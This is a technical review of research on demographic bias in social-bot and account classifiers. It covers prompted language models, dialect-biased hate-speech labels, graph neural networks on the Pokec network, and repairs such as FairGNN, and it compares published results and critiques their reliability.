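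Wang and Russakovsky suspect that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the age bias remained after full fine-tuning on more than twice as many pictures. Perhaps it persisted because the model had already learned to estimate age during pretraining, so fine-tuning had less to change.

Freezing also preserves improvements in an encoder, so it might be a good way to protect a debiased one. Jin and colleagues tested this with their debiased RoBERTa. The table shows the share of harmless texts that the final classifier wrongly flagged. The texts are newspaper sentences that mention a group in the first two rows and tweets in African American English in the third. The researchers assumed the tweets were harmless.

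| Debiased on | Then trained on | Encoder fine-tuned | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | Gab | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| Gab | Stormfront | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| First tweet dataset | Second tweet dataset | 18.8% | 35.2% |

Freezing the encoder helped in one case and nearly doubled the false positives in the other two. It lowered overall performance in all three. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

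If a bot detector uses a frozen encoder, a stereotype test that finds no bias in the encoder would therefore be only weak evidence that the detector is unbiased. Training on a balanced set of accounts might not prevent bias either. However, the image experiments trained only one new layer, while BotRGCN trains several layers after its encoder, including the GNN, and these could do more to reduce the influence of a biased feature.

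### Labels that penalise a dialect

Even an encoder without stereotypes would learn from prejudiced labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how this can happen with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model based on tweet locations and census data. In a widely used set of 24,783 tweets, the estimated likelihood that a tweet was in the dialect correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42.

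A classifier trained on this set wrongly classified as offensive 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white Americans. Its accuracy was nevertheless higher for tweets in African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. The true gap in false positives may be larger, because the researchers had to use the dataset's own labels to decide which tweets were inoffensive.

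Such a gap could arise without prejudice if tweets in one dialect really were offensive more often. To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements for each. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's judgements were that the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the annotators knew or had in mind. The researchers acknowledge that some annotators may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

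*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up study, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The annotators' own race made no difference to these ratings.

Prejudiced labels may also limit what debiasing can achieve. Jin and colleagues used the tweet set with the 0.42 correlation as the second dataset in their dialect experiment. When they fine-tuned a classifier directly on it with a penalty for bias, the classifier flagged slightly more tweets in African American English than it did without the penalty, possibly because training on the labels reinforced the bias that the penalty was meant to reduce.

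Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on their new labels, so they did not measure how much of the false-positive gap better annotation would remove. Researchers who relabel accounts to test a bot detector could likewise tell the new annotators each user's likely language or dialect.

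## Language models that classify accounts from a prompt

A developer can ask a large language model whether an account is a bot without training it for the task. The prompt contains the question, a description of the account and sometimes a few labelled examples. In Steed and colleagues' experiment, the biographies used for fine-tuning largely shaped the classifier's gaps. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned earlier, and prejudiced labels can affect it only through the examples in the prompt.

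Most models that people prompt have had a second round of training, called instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. A prompted classifier can inherit bias from either round.

### Pronouns and occupations before and after prompting

*Bias after Prompting*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, tested whether a model's stereotypes persist when it is prompted. It used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral (7 billion weights), Falcon (40 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion).

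Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences the pronoun could refer to either occupation, and in the other half only one reading is possible. Before prompting, the researchers let the model continue a text and recorded which occupation it linked to the pronoun. They then asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options, either alone or after three solved examples. The same measure served for both:

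$$b_o = P(o \mid \text{he}) - P(o \mid \text{she})$$

Here $P(o \mid \text{he})$ is how often the model chooses occupation $o$ when the sentence has a male pronoun, and $P(o \mid \text{she})$ is the same for a female pronoun. If a model chooses "mechanic" 70% of the time with male pronouns and 40% with female ones, $b_o$ is 30 percentage points. A model's overall bias is the average of $b_o$ across 40 occupations, ignoring the sign of each value. The correlation compares the 40 values before and after prompting.

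| Model | Bias before prompting | Question alone | After three examples | Lower of the two correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | unclear | 29.2 | 0.98 |

For the question alone, the paper reports the same eight results for Mistral as for Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake, so one figure for Mistral is unclear.

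The correlations were at least 0.94 in all four models. Instruction tuning does not explain this, since Mistral and Falcon had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 without it. But the two measurements use the same sentences and require the same choice, so a high correlation is not surprising. Steed and colleagues compared stereotypes about pronouns with errors in classifying biographies, which are much less alike. The Apple researchers wanted a single measure because mismatched ones may have hidden a link in earlier studies. Their result shows that a bias survives a change in the form of the question, but not that a stereotype about occupations would affect a different task, such as labelling accounts.

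For other traits, they gave one small model questions from BBQ-lite, a test of stereotypes in question answering. For each group, such as old people, they measured what share of the model's choices of that group were answers to negative questions. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The figure for age is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only two groups (old and not old) and five runs. Two points always lie on a straight line, so if the runs agree closely, the correlation has to be near 1 or −1 and shows little more than that the bias kept its direction.

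### Correlation and the size of the bias

Prompting cut the bias of Llama 3 70B from 22.0 to 9.9 points, but the correlation was 0.94. As with the biographies, the correlation reflects the pattern of the gaps across occupations, not their size.

The average bias does not measure harm either. Much of it comes from the ambiguous sentences, where neither occupation is the right answer. On the sentences with only one possible reading, the bias of Llama 3 70B was 2.7 points. The harm from a bot detector would depend on how many people in each group it wrongly flagged and what happened to their accounts.

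### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Plain instructions had little effect. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B for answers that promote gender equality, and its bias fell from 27.8 to 25.8 points. When they asked for misogynistic answers instead, the bias rose to 32.8. Across the four models, the correlations stayed at 0.92 or above whichever kind of answer they asked for.

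*Bias after Prompting* tested more elaborate ways to reduce bias. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain or reconsider its answers made the bias slightly worse. Two other methods had larger effects. One asks the question with neutral placeholders first, then again with the original words. The other tells the model the opposite of a stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table shows the bias in points, with the correlation in brackets.

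| Model | No repair | Neutral placeholders | Opposite stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | unclear (0.98) | 16.4 (0.95) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

The placeholders reduced the size of the gender bias in all four models, including Mistral, whose other runs without a repair had a bias of about 29 points. The researchers still conclude that no repair consistently stopped the transfer of bias, because they judge this by the correlation. The placeholders lowered Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences from 92.8% to 77.1%, but did not lower Mistral's. On BBQ-lite, the placeholders lowered accuracy on questions about physical appearance from 76.5% to 59.4%, and the correlation for age stayed at 0.97. The paper does not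 report the size of the bias on those questions.

Opposite stereotypes nearly tripled the bias of Llama 3 70B by pushing it in the other direction. To use this method, a developer needs to know the direction and strength of the model's bias. Nobody seems to have established which groups' accounts a prompted model tends to label as bots.

### Describing an account in a prompt

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, turned accounts from TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 into prompts for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT. One prompt gives 16 labelled examples and then lists the account's profile data in words. Another shows one of the account's posts with the most similar labelled posts from the training set. The model classifies each post separately, and the account gets the majority label. A third prompt combines profile and posts.

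The last two prompts add the neighbours. They list the accounts that follow the user and those the user follows, with information about each, either in random order or starting with the accounts whose posts are most similar to the user's. The final label is a majority vote over all five prompts.

Neighbours can still affect the result, even though this method uses no message passing. If a model associates certain names or places with bots, it might classify a user as a bot because those names or places appear in followers' profiles. The labelled example posts could also help some users more than others, because the examples chosen for someone who writes in a language that is rare in the training set will probably have little to do with that person's post.

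Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled examples. On TwiBot-20, prompted ChatGPT classified 76.6% of accounts correctly from profile data and 56.6% from posts. The second figure is hardly better than the accuracy of calling every account a bot. Fine-tuning raised the two figures to 81.2% and 76.7%, and the vote over all five fine-tuned versions reached 89.9%. The paper's claim that language models outperform earlier detectors therefore applies to fine-tuned models.

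Precision, recall and accuracy together imply that prompted ChatGPT labeled about a third of the humans as bots when it had only the profile data, and that the fine-tuned vote still labeled about a fifth of them as bots.

Feng and colleagues report no results by group. They only suggest that such detectors "might underserve certain users and communities" because of biases in the language model. They could test this with little extra work, since both versions of ChatGPT classified the same accounts. Comparing the two versions' false positives by language would show whether fine-tuning narrowed or widened an existing gap.

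A later prompted detector did no better. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* tested four Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, all much weaker than today's best models. The detector it reported classified 66.9% of TwiBot-20 accounts correctly, compared with 74.6% for a random forest trained on labelled accounts. The prompted detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of the human accounts as bots.

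### Inferring a user's traits from a handle

Some language models can look up an account themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only an X handle and asked for the user's age group, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. This is account classification, though the labels are personal traits instead of "bot" and "human".

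The researchers first created 48 synthetic accounts. X suspended 21, leaving 27 for the analysis, although the published accuracies fit 29 accounts better. GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, were less accurate about the age and status of the female accounts. A browsing version of Llama 3 8B labelled no accounts female and got every conservative's politics wrong. With so few accounts, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o had also written the accounts' posts and profiles to match the assigned traits, so a model could score well by recognising GPT-4o's stereotypes, such as those of an elderly conservative.

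The better evidence comes from 1,384 real accounts whose owners had stated their traits in a 2018 survey. The researchers tested only the two OpenAI models on these accounts.

| Trait | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 72% | 90% |
| Gender | 78% | 79% |
| Socioeconomic status | 88% | 65% |
| Political orientation | 59% | 42% |

Some of these figures may be high largely because certain answers are common. The "middle class" category combines three of the survey's five classes, and the "adult" age group covers ages 25 to 64, so a model that always chose these options might also score well.

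GPT-4o was significantly less accurate about the politics of conservatives than about those of liberals or moderates. The researchers had counted people who were "somewhat conservative" as moderates, so this finding concerns only those who called themselves strongly conservative, whom GPT-4o often failed to recognise as conservative. A biased bot detector would instead make more mistakes about conservatives when judging something other than their politics, and the study found no significant gap of that kind. Both models were about equally accurate on age, gender and status whatever the user's politics.

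GPT-4o's accuracy on political orientation ranged from 34% to 59% across six combinations of prompt wording and account identifier. Alizadeh and colleagues chose one combination that did fairly well throughout and used only that one to compare groups, so the gaps between groups might differ with another.

### Tests from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to compare a prompted bot detector's errors across groups of users. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* advises operators to monitor false positives by demographic group but gives no figures by group. Work on related tasks offers some clues.

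A language model can infer a trait that the prompt leaves out. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to guess whether users were Republicans or Democrats. The sample included 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their activity in partisan forums. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.61 on Reddit comments outside politics when it judged one forum's comments at a time. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses for each user. A bot detector that sees a whole account could therefore infer a user's politics from posts about other subjects, though it may not use that information. These scores are averages over the two parties, so they do not show whether the models made more mistakes about one party's users.

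Similarly, *DAIQ* (2025) reports that language models infer gender from a user's questions, partly by using occupational stereotypes that associate nursing with women and software work with men. Profile descriptions often mention a job, so the stereotypes measured with WinoBias could be relevant to accounts after all. Errors can also differ by gender when the task is not to identify gender. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), every language model tested made more mistakes about emotions in men's posts than in women's.

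The most recent test is a side experiment in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own traits in a survey, which makes its data on users unusually reliable. The researchers asked three models to infer the author's traits from a single post. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about race in 79% of the posts it answered, the same accuracy it would have had by always answering "White". It correctly identified 96% of White authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and 17% of Black authors.

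In the main experiment, the models chose 10 posts from each batch of 100. When they saw only the text, the share of Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower among the chosen posts than among the rest. This resembles a demographic parity gap, but it doesn't show that the choices were wrong. After the researchers controlled for topic, length and tone, the difference remained statistically significant only for Claude. Stating each author's traits in the prompt changed the choices little when the models already had data on followers and likes.

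The instruction had a larger effect. When Pagan and colleagues asked for popular posts, the models on average showed little preference between men and women. When they asked for posts that would start a debate, the share written by men was 11.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the others. GPT-4o Mini switched from favouring women to favouring men. A prompted bot detector may be just as sensitive to wording, so auditing one prompt would be little help in judging another, even with the same model.

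## Graph neural networks trained on the Pokec social network

Training a classifier with and without the graph, then scoring both versions by group, can show whether the graph widens the gap between two groups. BotRGCN's developers trained both versions but reported only overall performance. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021) reports scores by group for both. Its classifiers predicted the field of work of users on Pokec, a Slovak social network, so the results apply to account classification but not to bot detection.

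### The users, the label and the regions

Dai and Wang call Pokec the most popular social network in Slovakia and compare it to Facebook and Twitter. The anonymised data date from 2012 and cover the whole network. The survey *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network's size as 1.63 million users and 30.6 million links. Profiles include gender, age, hobbies, education and field of work.

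Dai and Wang drew two samples of Pokec users, 67,797 from the province of Žilina (Pokec-z) and 66,569 from Nitra (Pokec-n). Each sample contains users from two major regions of its province, and the region is the sensitive attribute. The two groups in a sample probably differ less than users from different countries would. *FairGC* (2026), which names the two provinces, also uses gender as a sensitive attribute.

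The label has two classes. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) describes one way to form them, in which every field of work with a code above 1 goes into the positive class. Neither class is obviously better for the user, whereas someone labeled a "bot" can lose their account. A gap on Pokec is therefore evidence of how GNNs behave, but it does not measure harm.

The classifiers used 59 profile attributes and no pretrained language model, so any inherited bias must come from the training data, including the links between users. About 95% of the links in Pokec-z join users from the same region, compared with about 54% if links were random, given the sizes of the two groups. The figures for Pokec-n are 96% and 59%.

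### Gaps with and without the graph

Dai and Wang trained a plain neural network on the profile attributes alone and two GNNs that also used the links: a GCN, which treats all neighbours alike, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A fourth model was the plain network with extra inputs from DeepWalk, a method that turns a user's position in the network into an embedding. Only 500 users had labels for training. The table gives averages over five runs, with the gaps in percentage points.

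| Sample and measure | Plain network | Plain network with DeepWalk | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, accuracy | 65.3% | 68.6% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| Pokec-z, demographic parity gap | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z, equal opportunity gap | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Pokec-n, accuracy | 63.1% | 66.3% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Pokec-n, demographic parity gap | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Pokec-n, equal opportunity gap | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |

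Adding the graph widened both gaps in both samples by 4.9 to 6.9 points compared with the plain network. The spread between runs was at most 1.5 points.

Message passing cannot be the whole cause, because the gaps also widened with DeepWalk, which does not use it. On Pokec-n, DeepWalk alone raised the demographic parity gap by 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the GCN. A user's position in the network probably reveals their region, regardless of how a classifier learns that position.

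Part of the demographic parity gap may also reflect a real difference between regions. If people in one region more often work in the fields that make up the positive class, a more accurate classifier will produce a gap closer to the true difference, which Dai and Wang do not report. Such a difference explains the equal opportunity gap less easily, because that gap compares only users whose correct label is positive.

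The researchers repeated the comparison on 403 NBA players, linked by their relationships on Twitter. The task was to predict whether a player earned more than the median salary, and the groups were American and overseas players. The equal opportunity gap rose from 6.1 points without the graph to 17.8 with the GCN. But the test set had only about 50 overseas players, of whom perhaps half earned more than the median, so one or two players could change the gap by several points.

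### How averaging neighbours can amplify a difference

Averaging over neighbours can make two groups easier to tell apart even though it brings their averages closer together. Suppose some feature averages 0 among users in region A and 0.5 among users in region B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each region. Each user has 9 neighbours, and each neighbour is from the user's own region with probability 0.8.

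The GNN replaces each user's value with the average of the neighbours' values. For a user in B, the expected result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. For a user in A, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. The raw difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3.

The spread within each region shrinks even more. An average of 9 independent values varies about a third as much as a single value, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.34. Measured in standard deviations, the difference between the regions is now 0.3 / 0.34, or about 0.88. In general,

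$$d_{\text{new}} = \frac{(2p-1)\,d}{\sqrt{\big(1+p(1-p)\,d^2\big)/n}}$$

where $d$ is the original difference in standard deviations, $p$ is the probability that a neighbour is from the user's own region, and $n$ is the number of neighbours. If the regions are equally large and the values follow a bell curve, someone who guesses a user's region from this feature will be right about 60% of the time before averaging and 67% afterwards.

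When $p$ is 0.5, every user's neighbours are an even mix of both regions and the difference falls to zero. When $p$ is 0.95, roughly the share of same-region links in Pokec-z, the difference rises to about 1.3. A GCN also includes the user's own value in the average, which raises the difference in the original example from 0.88 to about 0.99.

The calculation assumes that the neighbours' values are independent once their regions are known. In real networks they rarely are, because a user's friends often share interests or jobs. If these values had a correlation of 0.2, the spread would shrink only to about 0.55 and the standardised difference would also be about 0.55, hardly more than at the start. How much message passing amplifies a difference therefore depends on both how varied a user's friends are and how many come from the same group.

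Theoretical work points to similar conditions. *FMP* (2022) shows mathematically that averaging is more likely to increase bias when more links stay within a group and when users have more neighbours. *FairSIN* (2024) also attributes the leak of sensitive information to an excess of neighbours from the user's own group. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs does not prevent the leak, and *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that repeated rounds of message passing can make it worse.

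Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, looked for the effect in Pokec-z. They trained a GCN and a plain network to predict users' field of work without using their region. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the region from its output. The classifier assigned everyone to the larger region when it used the plain network's output, but with the GCN's output it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller region.

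This experiment shows that message passing makes a group easier to recognise, but a GNN will classify the group unfairly only if the training labels are also associated with it. Suppose a GNN can tell which of two regions an account comes from. If annotators labelled 10% of the accounts in each region as bots, the region by itself does not help the GNN predict the labels. If they labelled 10% in one region and 20% in the other, the GNN can reduce its training error by giving every account in the second region, including those run by humans, a higher bot score.

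*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites Dai and Wang for the claim that GNNs are less fair than plain neural networks because averaging over neighbours amplifies bias. The claim is too broad, since the effect depends on who is linked to whom and on how the label relates to the groups.

### FairGNN's repair

Dai and Wang's remedy, FairGNN, trains a GNN to hide the sensitive attribute while it learns the task. This requires the attribute for many users, but people often keep such information private. In the Pokec experiments, FairGNN received the regions of only 200 users.

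It first trains a separate GCN, the estimator, to fill in the missing regions from profiles and links. On Pokec-z, the estimator had an AUC of 0.80. A version without the links reached 0.69, so profiles alone contain some information about a user's region, and friendship links add more.

Next comes the adversary, a simple classifier that receives the main GNN's representation of a user and tries to recover the known or estimated region. The main GNN trains to predict the field of work and, at the same time, to make the adversary fail. If the adversary improves, the GNN has to remove more information about the region. This contest is called adversarial debiasing. Because such training can be unstable, FairGNN also penalises any direct association between region and prediction. The full objective is

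$$\min_{\theta_G,\,\theta_E}\;\max_{\theta_A}\;\; L_C + L_E + \alpha L_R - \beta L_A$$

Here $\theta_G$, $\theta_E$ and $\theta_A$ are the weights of the main GNN, the estimator and the adversary. $L_C$ is the main GNN's error on the field of work, $L_E$ is the estimator's error on the known regions, and $L_A$ is the adversary's error. The adversary maximises the whole expression by making $L_A$ small, while the main GNN minimises it by making $L_A$ large. Dai and Wang's separate definition of $L_A$ has the opposite sign, but the formula works only if $L_A$ is an error. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two fairness terms.

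$L_R$ is the absolute covariance between the estimated region and the prediction. Suppose half of the users come from each region, and the average predicted probability of the positive class is 0.6 in one region and 0.5 in the other. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dai and Wang set $\alpha$ to 100 for the GCN version, so this difference would add 2.5 to the objective. By comparison, a classifier that gave every user a probability of 0.5 would have an $L_C$ of only 0.69. The penalty therefore gives the GNN a strong incentive to make similar average predictions for the two regions.

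In the reported results on Pokec-z, FairGNN cut the GCN's demographic parity gap from 9.9 points to 0.9 and its equal opportunity gap from 9.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 70.0%. On Pokec-n, the demographic parity gap fell from 9.6 to 0.8, the equal opportunity gap fell from 12.8 to 1.1, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 70.1%. The GAT version had slightly smaller gaps.

Dai and Wang also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the estimator, the demographic parity gap on Pokec-z was much larger, because 200 known region labels were too few to train a good adversary. A weaker estimator that ignored the links worked almost as well as the full one. Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty left a gap smaller than the ordinary GNN's but larger than the full method's.

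Dai and Wang prove that a GNN that completely defeats the adversary has no demographic parity gap, even if some of the estimated regions are wrong. For the proof, they assume that among users from the same region, the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the main GNN's representations. They consider this generally true because the two networks share no weights. But both networks learn from the same profiles and links. If a user from region A has friends mostly in region B, the estimator is likely to assign the user to B, and the main GNN is likely to give the user a representation typical of B. The assumption therefore probably fails for such users.

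Giving each group the same share of positive labels may also be the wrong goal for bot detection, because one group may contain more bots. Researchers could instead apply the fairness terms only to accounts labelled human, which would target the false-positive gap. Another problem is that the estimator infers a trait that users may have chosen not to share. Other repairs change the links or the message passing.

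### Later tests of FairGNN

Other researchers have not matched these results. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) retested the plain network, the GCN and FairGNN in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, and Lin and colleagues retested the GCN and FairGNN. The table compares the results on Pokec-z, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
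|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | Plain network | 65.3% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Dai and Wang | GCN | 70.2% | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Dai and Wang | FairGNN (GCN version) | 70.0% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | GCN | 70.6% | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | FairGNN | 65.7% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Qian and colleagues | Plain network | 65.2% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Qian and colleagues | GCN | 69.4% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Qian and colleagues | FairGNN | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

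In Qian and colleagues' test, adding the graph still widened both gaps, but by 2.0 and 3.2 points instead of 6.1 and 6.9. On Pokec-n, it widened them by 1.3 and 3.0 points, though the 1.3-point increase is close to the spread between runs. On the basketball data, adding the graph reduced the demographic parity gap from 4.0 points to 2.0 but increased the equal opportunity gap.

FairGNN reduced the gaps in this test too, but it lost most of the accuracy that the graph had added, and a developer could have achieved much the same result by leaving out the links. On Pokec-z, it was less than a point more accurate than the plain network and had nearly the same gaps. On Pokec-n, it was 1.7 points less accurate than the plain network, and its gaps were about a point smaller, a difference well within the spread between runs.

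Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose which snapshot of a model to test, since its accuracy and gaps change as it trains. Qian and colleagues found that FairGNN's code discards snapshots below a preset accuracy and keeps the fairest of the rest. If a researcher applies this rule to a repaired model but picks the ordinary GNN by accuracy alone, the repair will look better than it is. When Qian and colleagues applied three common selection rules to another fairness method on a credit dataset, its demographic parity gap was 2.6, 5.6 or 8.2 points, depending on the rule.

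For their own comparison, they kept each model's fairest snapshot among those with nearly the best performance. This selection may have made the ordinary GCN look fairer too, which could explain why using the graph widened the gaps less than in Dai and Wang's experiment.

The data also differ: for Pokec-z, Qian and colleagues list the same 67,797 users as Dai and Wang, but 617,958 links instead of 882,765. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, notes that researchers have sampled Pokec in different ways. According to *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024), the public samples retain only 1% of the labels and sensitive attributes. If so, the test sets are small, and the spread between runs understates the uncertainty. The 2024 paper provides a rebuilt version with five job classes and gender as the sensitive attribute.

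A recent test is even less favourable to FairGNN. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), FairGNN's demographic parity gap on Pokec-z averaged 6.3 points, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary GAT. Both averages had a spread of about 3 points, so FairGNN may not have been worse than the GAT, but it did not come close to removing the gap.

### Banned crowdworkers and online shoppers

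Predicting who will be banned from a platform is closer to bot detection than predicting a field of work is. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) reports such a test on Tolokers, a dataset of users of a crowdsourcing platform, with education as the sensitive attribute. A GCN found different shares of the banned users in each education group, with a gap of 11.8 percentage points, and its demographic parity gap was 9.0 points. A GAT had gaps of 2.3 and 1.2 points but was worse at separating banned users from others, with an AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.75 for the GCN. The choice of GNN can therefore greatly affect the size of these gaps. The study does not report the false-positive gap.

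Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2022), in *Do Graph Neural Networks Build Fair User Models?*, studied GNNs that infer the gender of online shoppers from the products they click on. The data covered 166,958 users from Alibaba and 38,322 from JD, two Chinese shopping companies. The sensitive attribute was age, split into two groups. The split for JD was at 35, but Alibaba's data give only codes for the age ranges.

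They tested two GNNs. CatGCN links users who clicked on the same products, and RHGN uses a graph that contains both users and products. The table shows the results over ten runs, as reprinted in Purificato's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling*. Each gap is in percentage points and is followed by the spread between runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
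|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | CatGCN | 78.7% | 4.6 ± 1.9 | 14.7 ± 8.0 |
| Alibaba | RHGN | 81.2% | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 13.3 ± 8.6 |
| JD | CatGCN | 72.1% | 3.3 ± 1.3 | 5.0 ± 1.7 |
| JD | RHGN | 73.5% | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 4.1 ± 1.7 |

Always predicting the more common gender would be correct for 74.7% of the Alibaba users and 64.2% of the JD users, so both GNNs improved on that baseline, but not by much. RHGN's results on Alibaba show why one fairness measure is not enough. The model assigned the positive class to nearly equal shares of the two age groups, but the share of actual positives it correctly identified differed between the groups by more than 13 percentage points.

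The study also reports the sum of the group differences in true positive and true negative rates. This sum is only 1.2 to 2.8 points larger than the equal opportunity gap in the four tests. If both differences favoured the same age group, the false-positive gaps were probably about that small.

In a later summary, *Recent Advances in Fairness Analysis of User Profiling Approaches in E-Commerce*, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2023) conclude that RHGN is fairer because it can model several kinds of interaction, and that CatGCN's links between users amplify discrimination. There is little evidence for either explanation. RHGN had smaller demographic parity gaps, but the differences in the equal opportunity gap are too small to distinguish from chance. According to the thesis, clicks were the only kind of interaction in both datasets' graphs. Unlike Dai and Wang, the researchers did not compare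 either GNN with a version that had no graph.

The thesis adds the direction of each gap, which the original measures don't show. On Alibaba, CatGCN found a larger share of true positives in one age group and RHGN in the other, and their demographic parity gaps also pointed in opposite directions. The two GNNs may favour different groups, or someone may have swapped the codes for the age groups in one experiment, which would reverse both gaps.

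Another code does seem to have changed. The thesis lists a quarter of Alibaba's users in the positive class, but in a further run with all seven age groups, RHGN assigned between 72% and 92% of each group to that class. The run also shows that splitting the age groups into two halves can hide differences within each half. Purificato's split put one age group with a rate of 81% in the half that averaged 89%, and another with a rate of 89% in the half that averaged 80%.

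## Methods for reducing group gaps in graph neural networks, compared

FairGNN is one of many methods for reducing group gaps. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods on seven datasets under the same conditions, whereas Qian and colleagues had compared only two. The 2024 benchmark leaves out FairDrop, GraphPAR and FairINV, and Grad2Fair came later, so the evidence on those four comes from their own developers.

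### The 2024 benchmark

Seven of the ten methods aim to narrow gaps between groups. Two, FairWalk and CrossWalk, modify DeepWalk, which learns a user's embedding from random walks along the links. FairWalk balances how often the walks visit neighbours from each group, and CrossWalk steers the walks across group boundaries. The other five work with a GNN. FairGNN trains against an adversary, and NIFTY penalises a model whose representation of a user changes with the sensitive attribute. EDITS alters the data to make the groups' features more alike, FairEdit changes the links, and FairVGNN masks features that reveal the group.

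The datasets include the two Pokec samples and two co-authorship networks. The other three cover German bank clients, credit-card holders and American defendants. These three link people with similar records, so they are not social networks.

The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, followed by its demographic parity gap in percentage points.

| Method | Pokec-z | German credit | Defendants | Datasets too large for memory |
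|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, no repair | 0.67 / 5.5 | 0.57 / 10.4 | 0.87 / 6.5 | 0 |
| FairWalk | 0.65 / 0.6 | 0.54 / 3.4 | 0.72 / 4.7 | 0 |
| CrossWalk | 0.59 / 1.8 | 0.51 / 0.4 | 0.83 / 5.1 | 0 |
| GCN, no repair | 0.64 / 10.4 | 0.67 / 32.4 | 0.85 / 8.5 | 0 |
| FairGNN | 0.69 / 2.1 | 0.53 / 14.2 | 0.93 / 7.5 | 1 |
| NIFTY | 0.63 / 2.5 | 0.63 / 0.3 | 0.86 / 7.9 | 0 |
| EDITS | out of memory | 0.60 / 0.2 | 0.92 / 7.4 | 4 |
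| FairEdit | out of memory | 0.56 / 3.2 | 0.82 / 7.4 | 4 |
| FairVGNN | 0.71 / 6.3 | 0.65 / 3.1 | 0.85 / 6.5 | 2 |

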